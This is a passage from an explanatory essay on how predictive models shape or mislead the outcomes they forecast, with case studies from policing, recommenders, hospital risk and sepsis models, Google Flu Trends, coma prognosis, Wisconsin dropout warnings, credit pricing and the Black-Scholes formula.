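The United States has no comparable national ban, but several cities have given up these tools. Chicago dropped its list in 2019. Santa Cruz, an early user of PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020, and Oakland followed in 2021. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing its budget. PredPol's maker, by then called Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023, and part of its business went to SoundThinking, which had its own patrol-planning software.

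### Recommenders and the clicks they cause

Recommendation systems can create a similar feedback loop, with clicks in place of arrests. People click more on whatever is at the top of a list, and they can't click on something they never see. If a video site retrains its model on clicks and treats every click as a sign of taste, the effects of its own rankings may be counted as users' preferences.

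Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated 100 users with fixed tastes, each of whom chose one item at every step. Each choice depended on the item's appeal to the user and its place in the list. A user would choose the tenth item over the first only if it was about six times as appealing. They compared four common kinds of recommender with one that recommended items at random and an ideal one that had full information about users' tastes.

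The study paired each user with the most similar other user and measured the overlap in their choices by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. For example, two people who have each watched ten films, five of them the same, have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33. When the recommenders trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained at every step, overlap kept rising, but users did not get items they liked any better. The users with the worst recommendations tended to have overlap furthest above the ideal level.

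An item's position strongly influenced users' choices in this simulation, though Chaney and colleagues report that the results held under other assumptions about position. They also warn that testing a new recommender on old clicks favours methods similar to the one that produced those clicks. In preliminary tests, reweighting the data to account for the system's influence served users better and left them less alike. The urn correction relies on the same idea.

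Later simulations have used data from real shoppers and listeners. In *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025), online purchases became concentrated on items that were already popular, but some recommenders made shoppers more similar to each other and others made them slightly less similar. The most accurate recommender kept the overall variety of purchases close to its original level. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) tests an earlier finding that recommenders broaden the range of items each person consumes but narrow the range consumed by everyone combined. When the level of recommender use stayed fixed, each person's variety shrank as the feedback loop continued, for every recommender in both shopping and music.

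Chaney and Stewart also worked with Liu, Hu and colleagues on *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), which reports four experiments with nearly 9,000 people. The researchers manipulated video recommendations to create "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes", and found limited effects on political opinions. But participants used a purpose-built site and watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so months of such recommendations could have different effects.

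Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer experiment on a real platform. In 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and became more conservative in their political opinions, but the researchers detected no change in which party they supported. Switching to the chronological feed had little effect.

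This asymmetry likely arose because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they could still see after returning to a chronological feed. Earlier experiments on Meta's platforms might have missed such an effect, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, a summary of the study of 4,965 users. Those experiments switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it, so they could not show whether it had shaped those people's views before the experiment began.

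The X experiment measured the algorithm's influence, not the accuracy of its predictions. But if a platform uses the accounts people follow to predict what they want, its earlier recommendations can make later ones look more accurate.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) provides more direct evidence about retraining, from a field experiment in which an intervention gave a recommender new, informative data about its users. According to the paper, this corrected a mismatch between users' inferred and actual preferences and improved the recommendations in the long run. If that explanation is right, the system had settled on stable but inferior predictions that retraining on ordinary clicks had not corrected.

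A platform that randomly assigns users to two groups but trains one shared model on data from both has the same problem as the Los Angeles trial, because retraining can affect both groups. To measure the effects of retraining, the platform would have to train a separate model for each group, much as Salganik and Watts kept separate download counts for each of their musical worlds.

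## Deployed systems misled by correlations

A patrol forecast or a recommender can distort the records it later learns from. But a model can also mislead people before its predictions have changed anything, if the correlations in its training data are a poor guide to the decision at hand. The documented cases have four main causes: past treatment had already changed the outcomes, the model predicted a poor stand-in for what mattered, it used a shortcut in the data, or it relied on a pattern that did not last. Most of the cases come from medicine, where detailed records help researchers work out what went wrong. In some, researchers found the problem before the model reached any patients.

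### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one of the project's datasets, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted risk factors.

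The team was also testing a less accurate program that produced a list of readable rules. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an account by the computer scientist Rich Caruana, describes one of these rules: a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors on the project considered asthma a serious danger, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest.

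Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma do, because they get intensive care. Suppose also that 20% of the patients with asthma would die if they were sent home. A model trained on these records would correctly predict a 5% risk for patients with asthma. If a hospital then sent them home because of their low predicted risk, the prediction would be self-defeating, because acting on it would raise their death rate to 20%. The hospital would discover the mistake only through the deaths.

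The researchers knew several ways to correct how the neural network handled asthma, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else it had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy made pneumonia less dangerous. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern for asthma, but they could fix that by changing a single weight.

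In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues reexamined the records of 14,199 patients from the project. They used a newer method that draws a separate risk curve for each characteristic, so doctors can inspect them and redraw any that look wrong. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.843 for logistic regression. The new model also associated asthma with lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with those conditions had also received earlier or more aggressive care.

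More records of the same kind would not have solved the problem. The 46 recorded characteristics included nothing about treatment, and other hospitals' records would show the same pattern if their doctors also gave asthma patients priority. Even complete treatment records might have contained too few untreated asthma patients for a comparison, and withholding care at random to create one would be unethical. This case therefore needed the doctors' causal knowledge, but they could say only that the asthma weight should be positive, not how large it should be. Setting it to zero would merely treat asthma patients like anyone else with the same test results.

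Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model a good one for health insurers, who need to predict deaths under the usual care, but says it needs repair before it can guide treatment.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a commercial algorithm that helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm scores patients using their insurance claims from the previous year, but not their race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others above the 55th percentile.

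The score was supposed to identify the sickest patients, but it predicted their medical costs in the following year. Judged by cost, it was well calibrated for both Black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of illnesses. Possible reasons include difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in doctors and discrimination.

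Comparing the algorithm's predictions with actual costs could not have revealed this problem. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs and scores, and to health records for 49,618 patients. They then simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

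A realistic replacement for the algorithm would probably change the group less than that. The researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic illnesses. The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores.

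The manufacturer confirmed the bias using its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients with the same score by 84%.

The developers could have foreseen the bias with even a rough causal model, because a patient's costs depend on access to care as well as on illness. But correcting it only required choosing a better outcome to predict, mostly from data that health systems already had. This correction doesn't show that the patients selected for the programme are the ones it can help most. Obermeyer and colleagues describe identifying those patients as a causal problem, which health systems turn into a prediction problem by assuming that the sickest patients benefit most.

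### X-rays that give away the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays. The screening was simulated, and no hospital was using the networks. The labels marked pneumonia in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland.

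A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Its AUC was only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did much worse when tested on each original hospital separately, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

The combined score was higher because the network could also raise it by telling the hospitals apart. If we pick one image with pneumonia and one without at random, nearly three quarters of the time the first will be from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861.

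Another network, trained to identify the hospital where an image was taken, was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two places. One clue was the metal token that technicians put in the corner of an image to mark left or right, but most other parts of the image also revealed the hospital. Within Mount Sinai, a network correctly told ward patients from emergency patients every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards.

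Zech and colleagues then tested the explanation by changing how often pneumonia occurred at each hospital in the training data, while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia. Still, this controlled experiment is stronger evidence of a cause than an ordinary case report. It also suggests that better data can fix the problem, by balancing disease rates across hospitals and testing the network somewhere new.

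Models for detecting COVID-19 had similar problems. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021) found in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* that such networks were accurate on images from the sources they had trained on but poor on images from new sources. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* describes a systematic review which concluded that such models were unfit for clinical use because of flawed methods and biases.

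Testing at a new hospital can't expose a shortcut that works in every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network might learn to detect the tube, which is much easier to see than the collapse. It could then score well wherever doctors use chest tubes, yet miss new patients in the emergency department who don't have one. To recognize this shortcut, someone has to know that doctors insert the tube because they have already diagnosed the collapse.

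### Sepsis alerts that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model that updated each patient's sepsis risk several times an hour. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. One of the model's inputs was whether the patient had received antibiotics, and doctors often give antibiotics because they already suspect an infection.

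Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much the model knew before the doctors acted. They used records of 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They repeated the test with progressively earlier cut-offs:

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
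|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, patients the model flagged were no more likely to have sepsis than patients picked at random. In 85% of sepsis cases, signs of treatment, including tests and drugs, appeared before the patient met the formal definition. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who worked on the study, says the team suspects that some of the model's data encode doctors' suspicion of sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage.

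Some of the fall in AUC may have other causes. An earlier cut-off leaves the model with less information. It can also give patients with sepsis less time to reach a high score than patients without sepsis, who may have their whole stay. Whatever the cause, the model gave Michigan's doctors little useful warning before they acted.

A causal model would have shown that the antibiotics were probably a result of the doctors' suspicion, and so a poor input for a model meant to warn those doctors. But the researchers could detect the problem from the timestamps already in the records.

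Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics or relevant tests. The new version therefore seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions, although *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that its inputs still include medicines and procedures. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version.

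The 2026 study also found a possible source of self-fulfilling predictions. Its definition of sepsis required signs of organ failure and a suspected infection, and an infection counted as suspected only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to do both. If the patient's organs were failing for some other reason, the records would then show a case of sepsis, and the alert would look correct.

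Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy. They consider a large effect less likely because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, and because recorded sepsis rates did not change when they switched to the new one. But if both versions' alerts led doctors to order the same extra tests and antibiotics, the switch would not have changed the rates.

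Patients may also meet the definition of sepsis too late for a warning based on it to help. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met a widely used definition. A model could predict an hour or two ahead that a patient will meet that definition and still be too late to influence treatment.

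### Flu searches

Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used internet searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure from medical reports, but usually about two weeks late. Google hoped to provide it almost immediately.

To build Google Flu Trends, Google compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 past data points on flu and chose the terms that matched best. If these points had been independent, almost certainly none of 50 million unrelated terms would have had a correlation above 0.2 with them by chance. But the data covered only a few winters, so any search that became more popular each winter could match well. Searches about high school basketball did, and the developers removed such terms by hand. The model then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived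 outside the usual flu season.

Google updated the model that year, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 out of 108 weeks. At one point in the 2012–13 season, they were more than double the CDC's figure. Over the period, their average error was about 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple projection from old CDC reports. Combining those reports with Google's estimates reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information, but Google's model used it badly.

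Changes to Google's own search engine are a more likely cause of the model's errors than alarming news, which was commonly said to have led healthy people to search for flu. News may have contributed, but the model had made no such errors during earlier flu scares, and the new errors lasted two years. In 2011 Google began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the model's errors. The evidence is circumstantial, however, because Google never published the 45 search terms the model used.

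The model needed only a stable relation between searches and flu, but Google's engineers were probably changing that relation. Google could have seen the danger by listing everything that makes people search for flu, but fresh data alone would have corrected most of the errors. Each week's error helped predict the next, so Google could have adjusted the model whenever a new CDC report came out. It revised the model again in October 2013, but *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, an evaluation of the following flu season, found continuing problems. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

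### How common these failures are

Case reports prove that such failures happen, even in systems that affect millions of people, but they do not show how often. The reported cases are not a random sample, because researchers are more likely to investigate a model they already doubt and more likely to publish a striking failure than a routine success. Even a single model's measured performance can vary widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version of Epic's sepsis model produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

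Many failures may also go unnoticed. Companies seldom give outsiders the access that Obermeyer and colleagues had, and people are most likely to spot a misleading correlation when it looks absurd. The asthma rule stood out because the doctors knew that asthma was dangerous. In the 1990s, the same project's researchers did not recognise its similar patterns for chest pain and chronic lung disease, even after they had learned from the asthma rule what to look for.

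## Evidence from hospitals, schools and financial markets

A case report can show that a prediction misled people, but not what would have happened if they had ignored it. To find that out, researchers need a comparison group of similar people whose predictions nobody acted on. Rosenthal and Jacobson created one at Oak School by picking names at random. Researchers cannot ethically choose at random which coma patients to let die, but comparisons sometimes arise by accident, as when doctors in one country keep treating patients whom doctors elsewhere would not, or when a school authority gives different labels to two almost identical pupils.

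### Coma after cardiac arrest

Many cardiac arrest patients stay in a coma after doctors restart their hearts, because their brains went without oxygen. If doctors still see signs of severe brain damage after a few days, they often withdraw life support, and the patient almost always dies. As with Mertens's imaginary patients, Avery and Blake, the death matches the prognosis whether or not the patient would have recovered on life support. Researchers who count such deaths as correct predictions may therefore overrate the tests used to make the prognosis.

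Most studies of these tests do little to address the problem. Khaliq, Pomar Forero and colleagues, in *Do Neuroprognostic Studies in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors Report Factors*, reviewed 221 studies published up to the end of 2022. About half mentioned the risk of a self-fulfilling prophecy, and 19% described steps to reduce it. Only one reported keeping the result of the test under study out of decisions about life support.

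*Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome* (Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares patients whose life support was withdrawn with patients in South Korea and parts of Italy, where doctors rarely withdraw it. The study started with 497 patients from two large international trials. Their doctors had withdrawn life support at least partly because they expected severe brain damage, and had waited more than 72 hours, as European guidelines recommend. The median wait was about six days. The controls were 975 Korean and 245 Italian patients who had stayed on treatment.

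The guidelines also advise doctors to look for at least two unfavourable signs before they predict a poor outcome. Examples are pupils that do not react to light and a brain that does not respond to electrical pulses at the wrist. Lagebrant and colleagues paired each patient with a control who had the same number of these signs and a similar propensity score. This score estimates how likely doctors were to withdraw treatment, given facts such as the patient's age, the heart's rhythm and how long it took to restart. The table shows the results after six months. A recovery counts as good if the patient could manage basic daily activities alone.

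| Matched patients | Good recovery after withdrawal | Good recovery among controls | Controls who survived with severe disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more signs, Korean controls | 0 of 133 | 0 of 133 | 20 (15%) |
| Two or more signs, Italian controls | 0 of 69 | 0 of 69 | 17 (25%) |
| Any number of signs, Korean controls | 1 of 298 (0.3%) | 55 of 298 (18%) | 41 (14%) |
| Any number of signs, Italian controls | 0 of 166 | 43 of 166 (26%) | 37 (22%) |

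For patients with two or more signs, there is no evidence that withdrawing treatment prevented a good recovery, but Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that 23% of them would have survived with severe disability if treatment had continued. For that 23%, a prognosis of death would have been self-fulfilling, while a prognosis of "poor outcome" would have been correct whether or not treatment continued, because it covers both death and severe disability.

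Among controls with an uncertain prognosis, meaning fewer than two signs, the rate of good recovery was higher than the 18–26% given in the paper's abstract. The full results show that those percentages cover all the matched controls, including those with two or more signs, none of whom recovered well. Excluding them raises the rate to 55 out of 148 (37%) for the Korean controls and 43 out of 94 (46%) for the Italian ones. If the matching is sound, withdrawing treatment from a patient with an uncertain prognosis is far more dangerous than the abstract's figures would indicate.

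The true rates are probably lower, though, because the matching did not account for how long patients stayed unconscious. A patient whose doctors withdrew treatment on day six had not woken by then, while some of the controls may have woken on day three or four. Doctors may also have had reasons for pessimism that nobody recorded. And the two groups received different care, since one came from randomised trials and the other from observational studies.

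The matched Korean controls also had fewer tests for unfavourable signs than the patients they were matched with (a median of two, compared with four). Some controls may have had signs that nobody looked for, which would make the loss from withdrawal look smaller than it was. But doctors may also have ordered fewer tests for patients who were visibly improving, which would make the loss look larger.

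Lagebrant and colleagues also compared whole groups of patients, including those whose treatment nobody withdrew. After matching, 31–32% recovered well both where doctors could withdraw treatment and where they rarely did. The similar rates are only weak evidence that withdrawing treatment did little harm. The researchers estimate that about 88 patients would have recovered well if doctors had not withdrawn their treatment. That is only 3% of the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials, and slightly better care in those trials could have hidden a difference of that size.

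### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* (2025), studied 2,391 patients at one American hospital who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died in circumstances that left their chances of recovery uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 because of a poor neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because pessimism might have led doctors to treat them less intensively.

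The researchers recruited 38 specialists from several countries. At least three of them reviewed each case, including the original brain scans and recordings, and separately estimated the patient's chance of leaving hospital awake if treatment had continued.

| Chance of leaving hospital awake | All experts put it below this level | Experts disagreed | All experts put it at this level or above |
|---|---|---|---|
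| 1% | 36% of cases | 48% | 16% |
| 5% | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| 10% | 86% | 13% | 1% |

Elmer and colleagues emphasise that in 64% of cases at least one expert saw a chance of 1% or more. That is a low threshold, and the median estimate was below 1%. But families often make these decisions after hearing that there is no hope, so it matters when experts disagree about whether a patient has any real chance.

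Nobody can check these estimates, because the patients are dead. The experts knew that, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had also learned mostly by watching patients die after doctors withdrew treatment, so their judgement may contain the bias that the study was meant to measure. To test the experts' judgement, the researchers included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome. The experts gave all of them more than a 25% chance, but those case files ran up to the day the patient left hospital, so the outcome may have been fairly obvious.

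The experts' estimates were much lower than those from the matched comparison. The experts unanimously gave a 10% or better chance of recovery in only 1% of cases, while Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 18% of their patients would have recovered well. Elmer and colleagues also used a looser definition of recovery, which included people who were awake but dependent on others and should have raised the experts' estimates. The gap probably arises partly because experts underestimate patients they never get to see recover, and partly because the Korean and Italian controls were healthier than their recorded data suggested. Neither study can show how much each contributes.

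### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

A school's warning that a pupil may drop out is meant to be self-defeating, because it should lead the school to help the pupil stay. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), which predicted each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Twice a year, schools received a list of names marked green for low risk, yellow for moderate risk or red for high risk, according to Route Fifty's *Takeaways from our investigation into Wisconsin’s racially inequitable dropout algorithm* (2023).

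*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied about 215,000 pupils with DEWS scores. The scores ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of pupils labelled green graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labelled yellow and just under 70% of those labelled red.

This accuracy is not a good sign for a system that was meant to change the outcome. If extra help had brought the red and yellow pupils up to 97% as well, the colours would have had an AUC of 0.5 and DEWS would have been a triumph. (The opposite can happen too, since a prediction can stay accurate while acting on it does harm.)

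The researchers measured the effect of the labels by using the way DEWS assigned them. DEWS added a margin of about 3 percentage points to each pupil's predicted chance of graduating, and gave a red label if the total was still below 78.5%. A pupil with a predicted chance of 75.4% got a red label, while a pupil with 75.6% got a yellow label. Two such pupils hardly differ except in their labels, so any sudden jump in graduation at the threshold is probably an effect of the label. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They fit one line to the graduation rates just below the threshold and another to those just above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the threshold.

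For the 1,888 pupils within one percentage point of the threshold, a red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). A yellow label instead of a green one had an estimated effect of 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). A web page from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where one of the authors works, says that the system "showed no effect", but the data are consistent with a large benefit as well as with no effect. An effect of 4.8 points would be about as large as the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles.

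Even so, the effect would barely show in the state's figures. Only 11% of pupils got a red label, so a 4.8-point rise in their graduation rate would raise the statewide rate by about half a point.

The design also can't show what would have happened without any list, because it compares a red label with a yellow one. If a school worked down the list by score and ignored the colours, pupils on either side of the threshold would get the same help, and the study would find no effect however useful the list was. Pupils far below the threshold might also respond differently from those near it.

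DEWS scores were also too pessimistic. Among white pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating, roughly 80% graduated. Successful warnings would produce a gap in this direction, but the label's estimated effect was about five points, so most of the 45-point gap must be ordinary prediction error. The scores were less pessimistic for non-white pupils. Among those given about a 60% chance, 80% graduated. A school that helped the pupils with the lowest scores first would therefore have put white pupils ahead of non-white pupils who were just as likely to drop out.

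### Why accurate warnings changed so little

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* notes that the state gave schools scores showing which pupils to worry about, but issued no prescriptive guidance on acting on them and did not systematically record what help pupils received. A red label might have led to tutoring in one school and nothing in another. About a third of districts did not regularly log in to see the scores.

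The scores may also have added little to what schools could have worked out more simply. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as size and average marks. Among the 11% of pupils whom the full model rated most likely to drop out, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of the same share picked by the simpler model. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for a tenth of its dropouts.

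Perdomo and colleagues conclude that helping whole schools would do as much good as helping individually chosen pupils. This assumes that help works equally well for both groups, which they cannot confirm from their data. Help might work better for the pupils picked by the simpler model, who had higher marks and attendance and so were closer to graduating. But a plan based on schools would overlook struggling pupils in good schools.

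The main obstacle was probably a shortage of effective help. Perdomo and colleagues describe two randomised trials that found little benefit from other early warning systems. The larger trial included 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils, and about half the schools adopted a warning system. After a year, slightly fewer pupils in those schools were chronically absent, but the researchers found no effect on suspensions or low marks. Schools had trouble putting the system into practice. The other trial, which ran for two years in 41 schools, reached similar conclusions.

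Warnings, even very effective ones, would also have taken years to influence later models' scores. The model that scored eighth-grade pupils in 2020–21 was trained on pupils who had been in that grade between 2011 and 2016, because the state had to wait to see who graduated.

### Does dearer credit cause default?

Citron and Pasquale argue that a bad credit score makes default more likely by raising a person's costs. This is hard to confirm from lenders' records, because borrowers who pay high interest may default more often for other reasons. The lender may have correctly judged them risky, or only people already in trouble may have accepted such terms.

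Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these explanations in an experiment with a South African lender that typically charged about 200% a year. The lender mailed offers with randomly chosen interest rates to about 58,000 former clients. Some of those who accepted learned only after the lender had approved them that they would pay a lower rate than the letter said. Comparing borrowers who had accepted the same high offer but paid different rates isolates the effect of the price. Comparing borrowers who had accepted different offers but paid the same rate shows whether expensive offers attract riskier borrowers. The offered rate made no difference to default, according to a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, so expensive offers did not attract riskier borrowers.

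Karlan and Zinman estimate that "perhaps 13% to 21%" of default was due to moral hazard, meaning here that a loan's terms weakened borrowers' reasons to repay it. They call this a rough estimate. It may not measure the effect of more expensive credit alone, because the experiment also tested moral hazard by promising some borrowers cheaper future loans if they repaid on time.

A later trial in Mexico provides clearer evidence. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which a bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders to annual interest rates between 15% and 45%. Over 26 months, about 19% of borrowers defaulted. Charging 15% instead of 45% reduced the default rate by 2.5 percentage points. Regulators at Mexico's central bank had predicted a reduction of 8.6 points.

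Higher interest rates therefore do cause some defaults, but in this trial a very large difference in rates had a modest effect. Suppose a lender had used a random score to charge half of these borrowers 45% and the other half 15%. About 19% of the first group and 16.5% of the second would have defaulted, and the score would have had an AUC of about 0.52. The AUC was 0.60 in the earlier invented example, where the higher charge doubled the risk of default.

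The interest rate had no detectable effect on the newest borrowers, who defaulted about twice as often as long-standing ones. A score is based on the least information about the newest borrowers and is most likely to be wrong about them, but in this trial, charging them a high rate because of a mistaken score would not have caused the defaults it predicted.

Castellanos and colleagues matched the cardholders to Mexico's social security records and looked at people who lost their jobs when their employers cut staff. Job loss raised default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest rates over the same period. This estimate is less secure than the one for interest rates, because job losses were not assigned at random. But the comparison suggests that higher interest rates had little effect because they cost borrowers much less than losing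 a job did. For every 1,000 pesos that borrowers lost, default rose by about the same amount (0.36 to 0.51 points), whether the cause was job loss or the terms of the card.

Harsher terms can also have opposite effects at different times. Doubling the card's minimum monthly payment raised default by 0.8 percentage points during the trial, when people had to find the extra money. It lowered default by about a percentage point in the years afterwards, possibly because they had paid off more of their debt. If the lender had doubled the payment in response to a bad credit score, the prediction of default would have been slightly self-fulfilling at first and self-defeating later.

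Both trials are strong evidence about the price of credit, but neither varied anyone's score. A bad score can also lead several lenders to refuse someone at once, or change how borrowers think others see them, as in Bauer and Gill's investment game. Neither trial tested these effects, so the total effect of a worse score remains unknown.

### The formula that traders adopted

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, up to or on a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost:

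C = S × N(d₁) − K × e^(−rT) × N(d₂)

where d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T) and d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

Here S is the share's current price, K the strike price, T the time left in years and r the interest rate on a safe loan. N(d) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below d, and σ is the share's volatility, a measure of how much its price moves. If the share price and the strike price are both $100, the option has a year left, the interest rate is 5% and the volatility is 20%, the option should cost $10.45. At 30% volatility, it should cost $14.23.

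Anyone can look up all of these numbers except the volatility. Traders can also run the formula backwards to find the volatility at which it gives an option's market price. If the formula is right, this implied volatility should be the same for every option on the same share that expires on the same date, whatever its strike price.

The first modern options exchange opened in Chicago in the year the Black-Scholes option-pricing formula appeared. *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003), a sociologist's history of the formula, reports that early Chicago prices fit it badly, even worse than prices in the older, informal New York market. By the second half of the 1970s, the differences between Chicago prices and the formula's had become too small to matter economically.

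MacKenzie attributes this partly to traders' use of the formula. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices, which they used to find options that were overpriced or underpriced relative to others on the same share. If one option implies a volatility of 20% and another implies 30%, a trader who believes the formula buys the first and sells the second. These trades raise the first price and lower the second, which brings the two implied volatilities closer together.

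The formula also helped make its own assumptions more realistic. It assumes that trading costs nothing and that anyone can borrow freely to buy shares, neither of which was close to true in 1973. Regulators later let options dealers borrow the full cost of shares they bought to offset their risks, provided their holdings stayed close to what the theory recommended. The theory also made options look less like gambling, which helped the exchange grow. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concludes that the theory succeeded because traders used it and markets changed to fit it, not because it had discovered an existing pattern.

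A simpler explanation is that the formula was correct and traders gradually learned to use it. MacKenzie replies that its fit got worse again after 19 October 1987, when American share prices had their largest one-day fall. The formula assumes that large price jumps are extremely rare, and under that assumption the fall in one kind of share contract had a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁶⁰. Since then, options that protect against a crash have cost more than the formula allows, so implied volatility varies with the strike price, a pattern traders call the skew.

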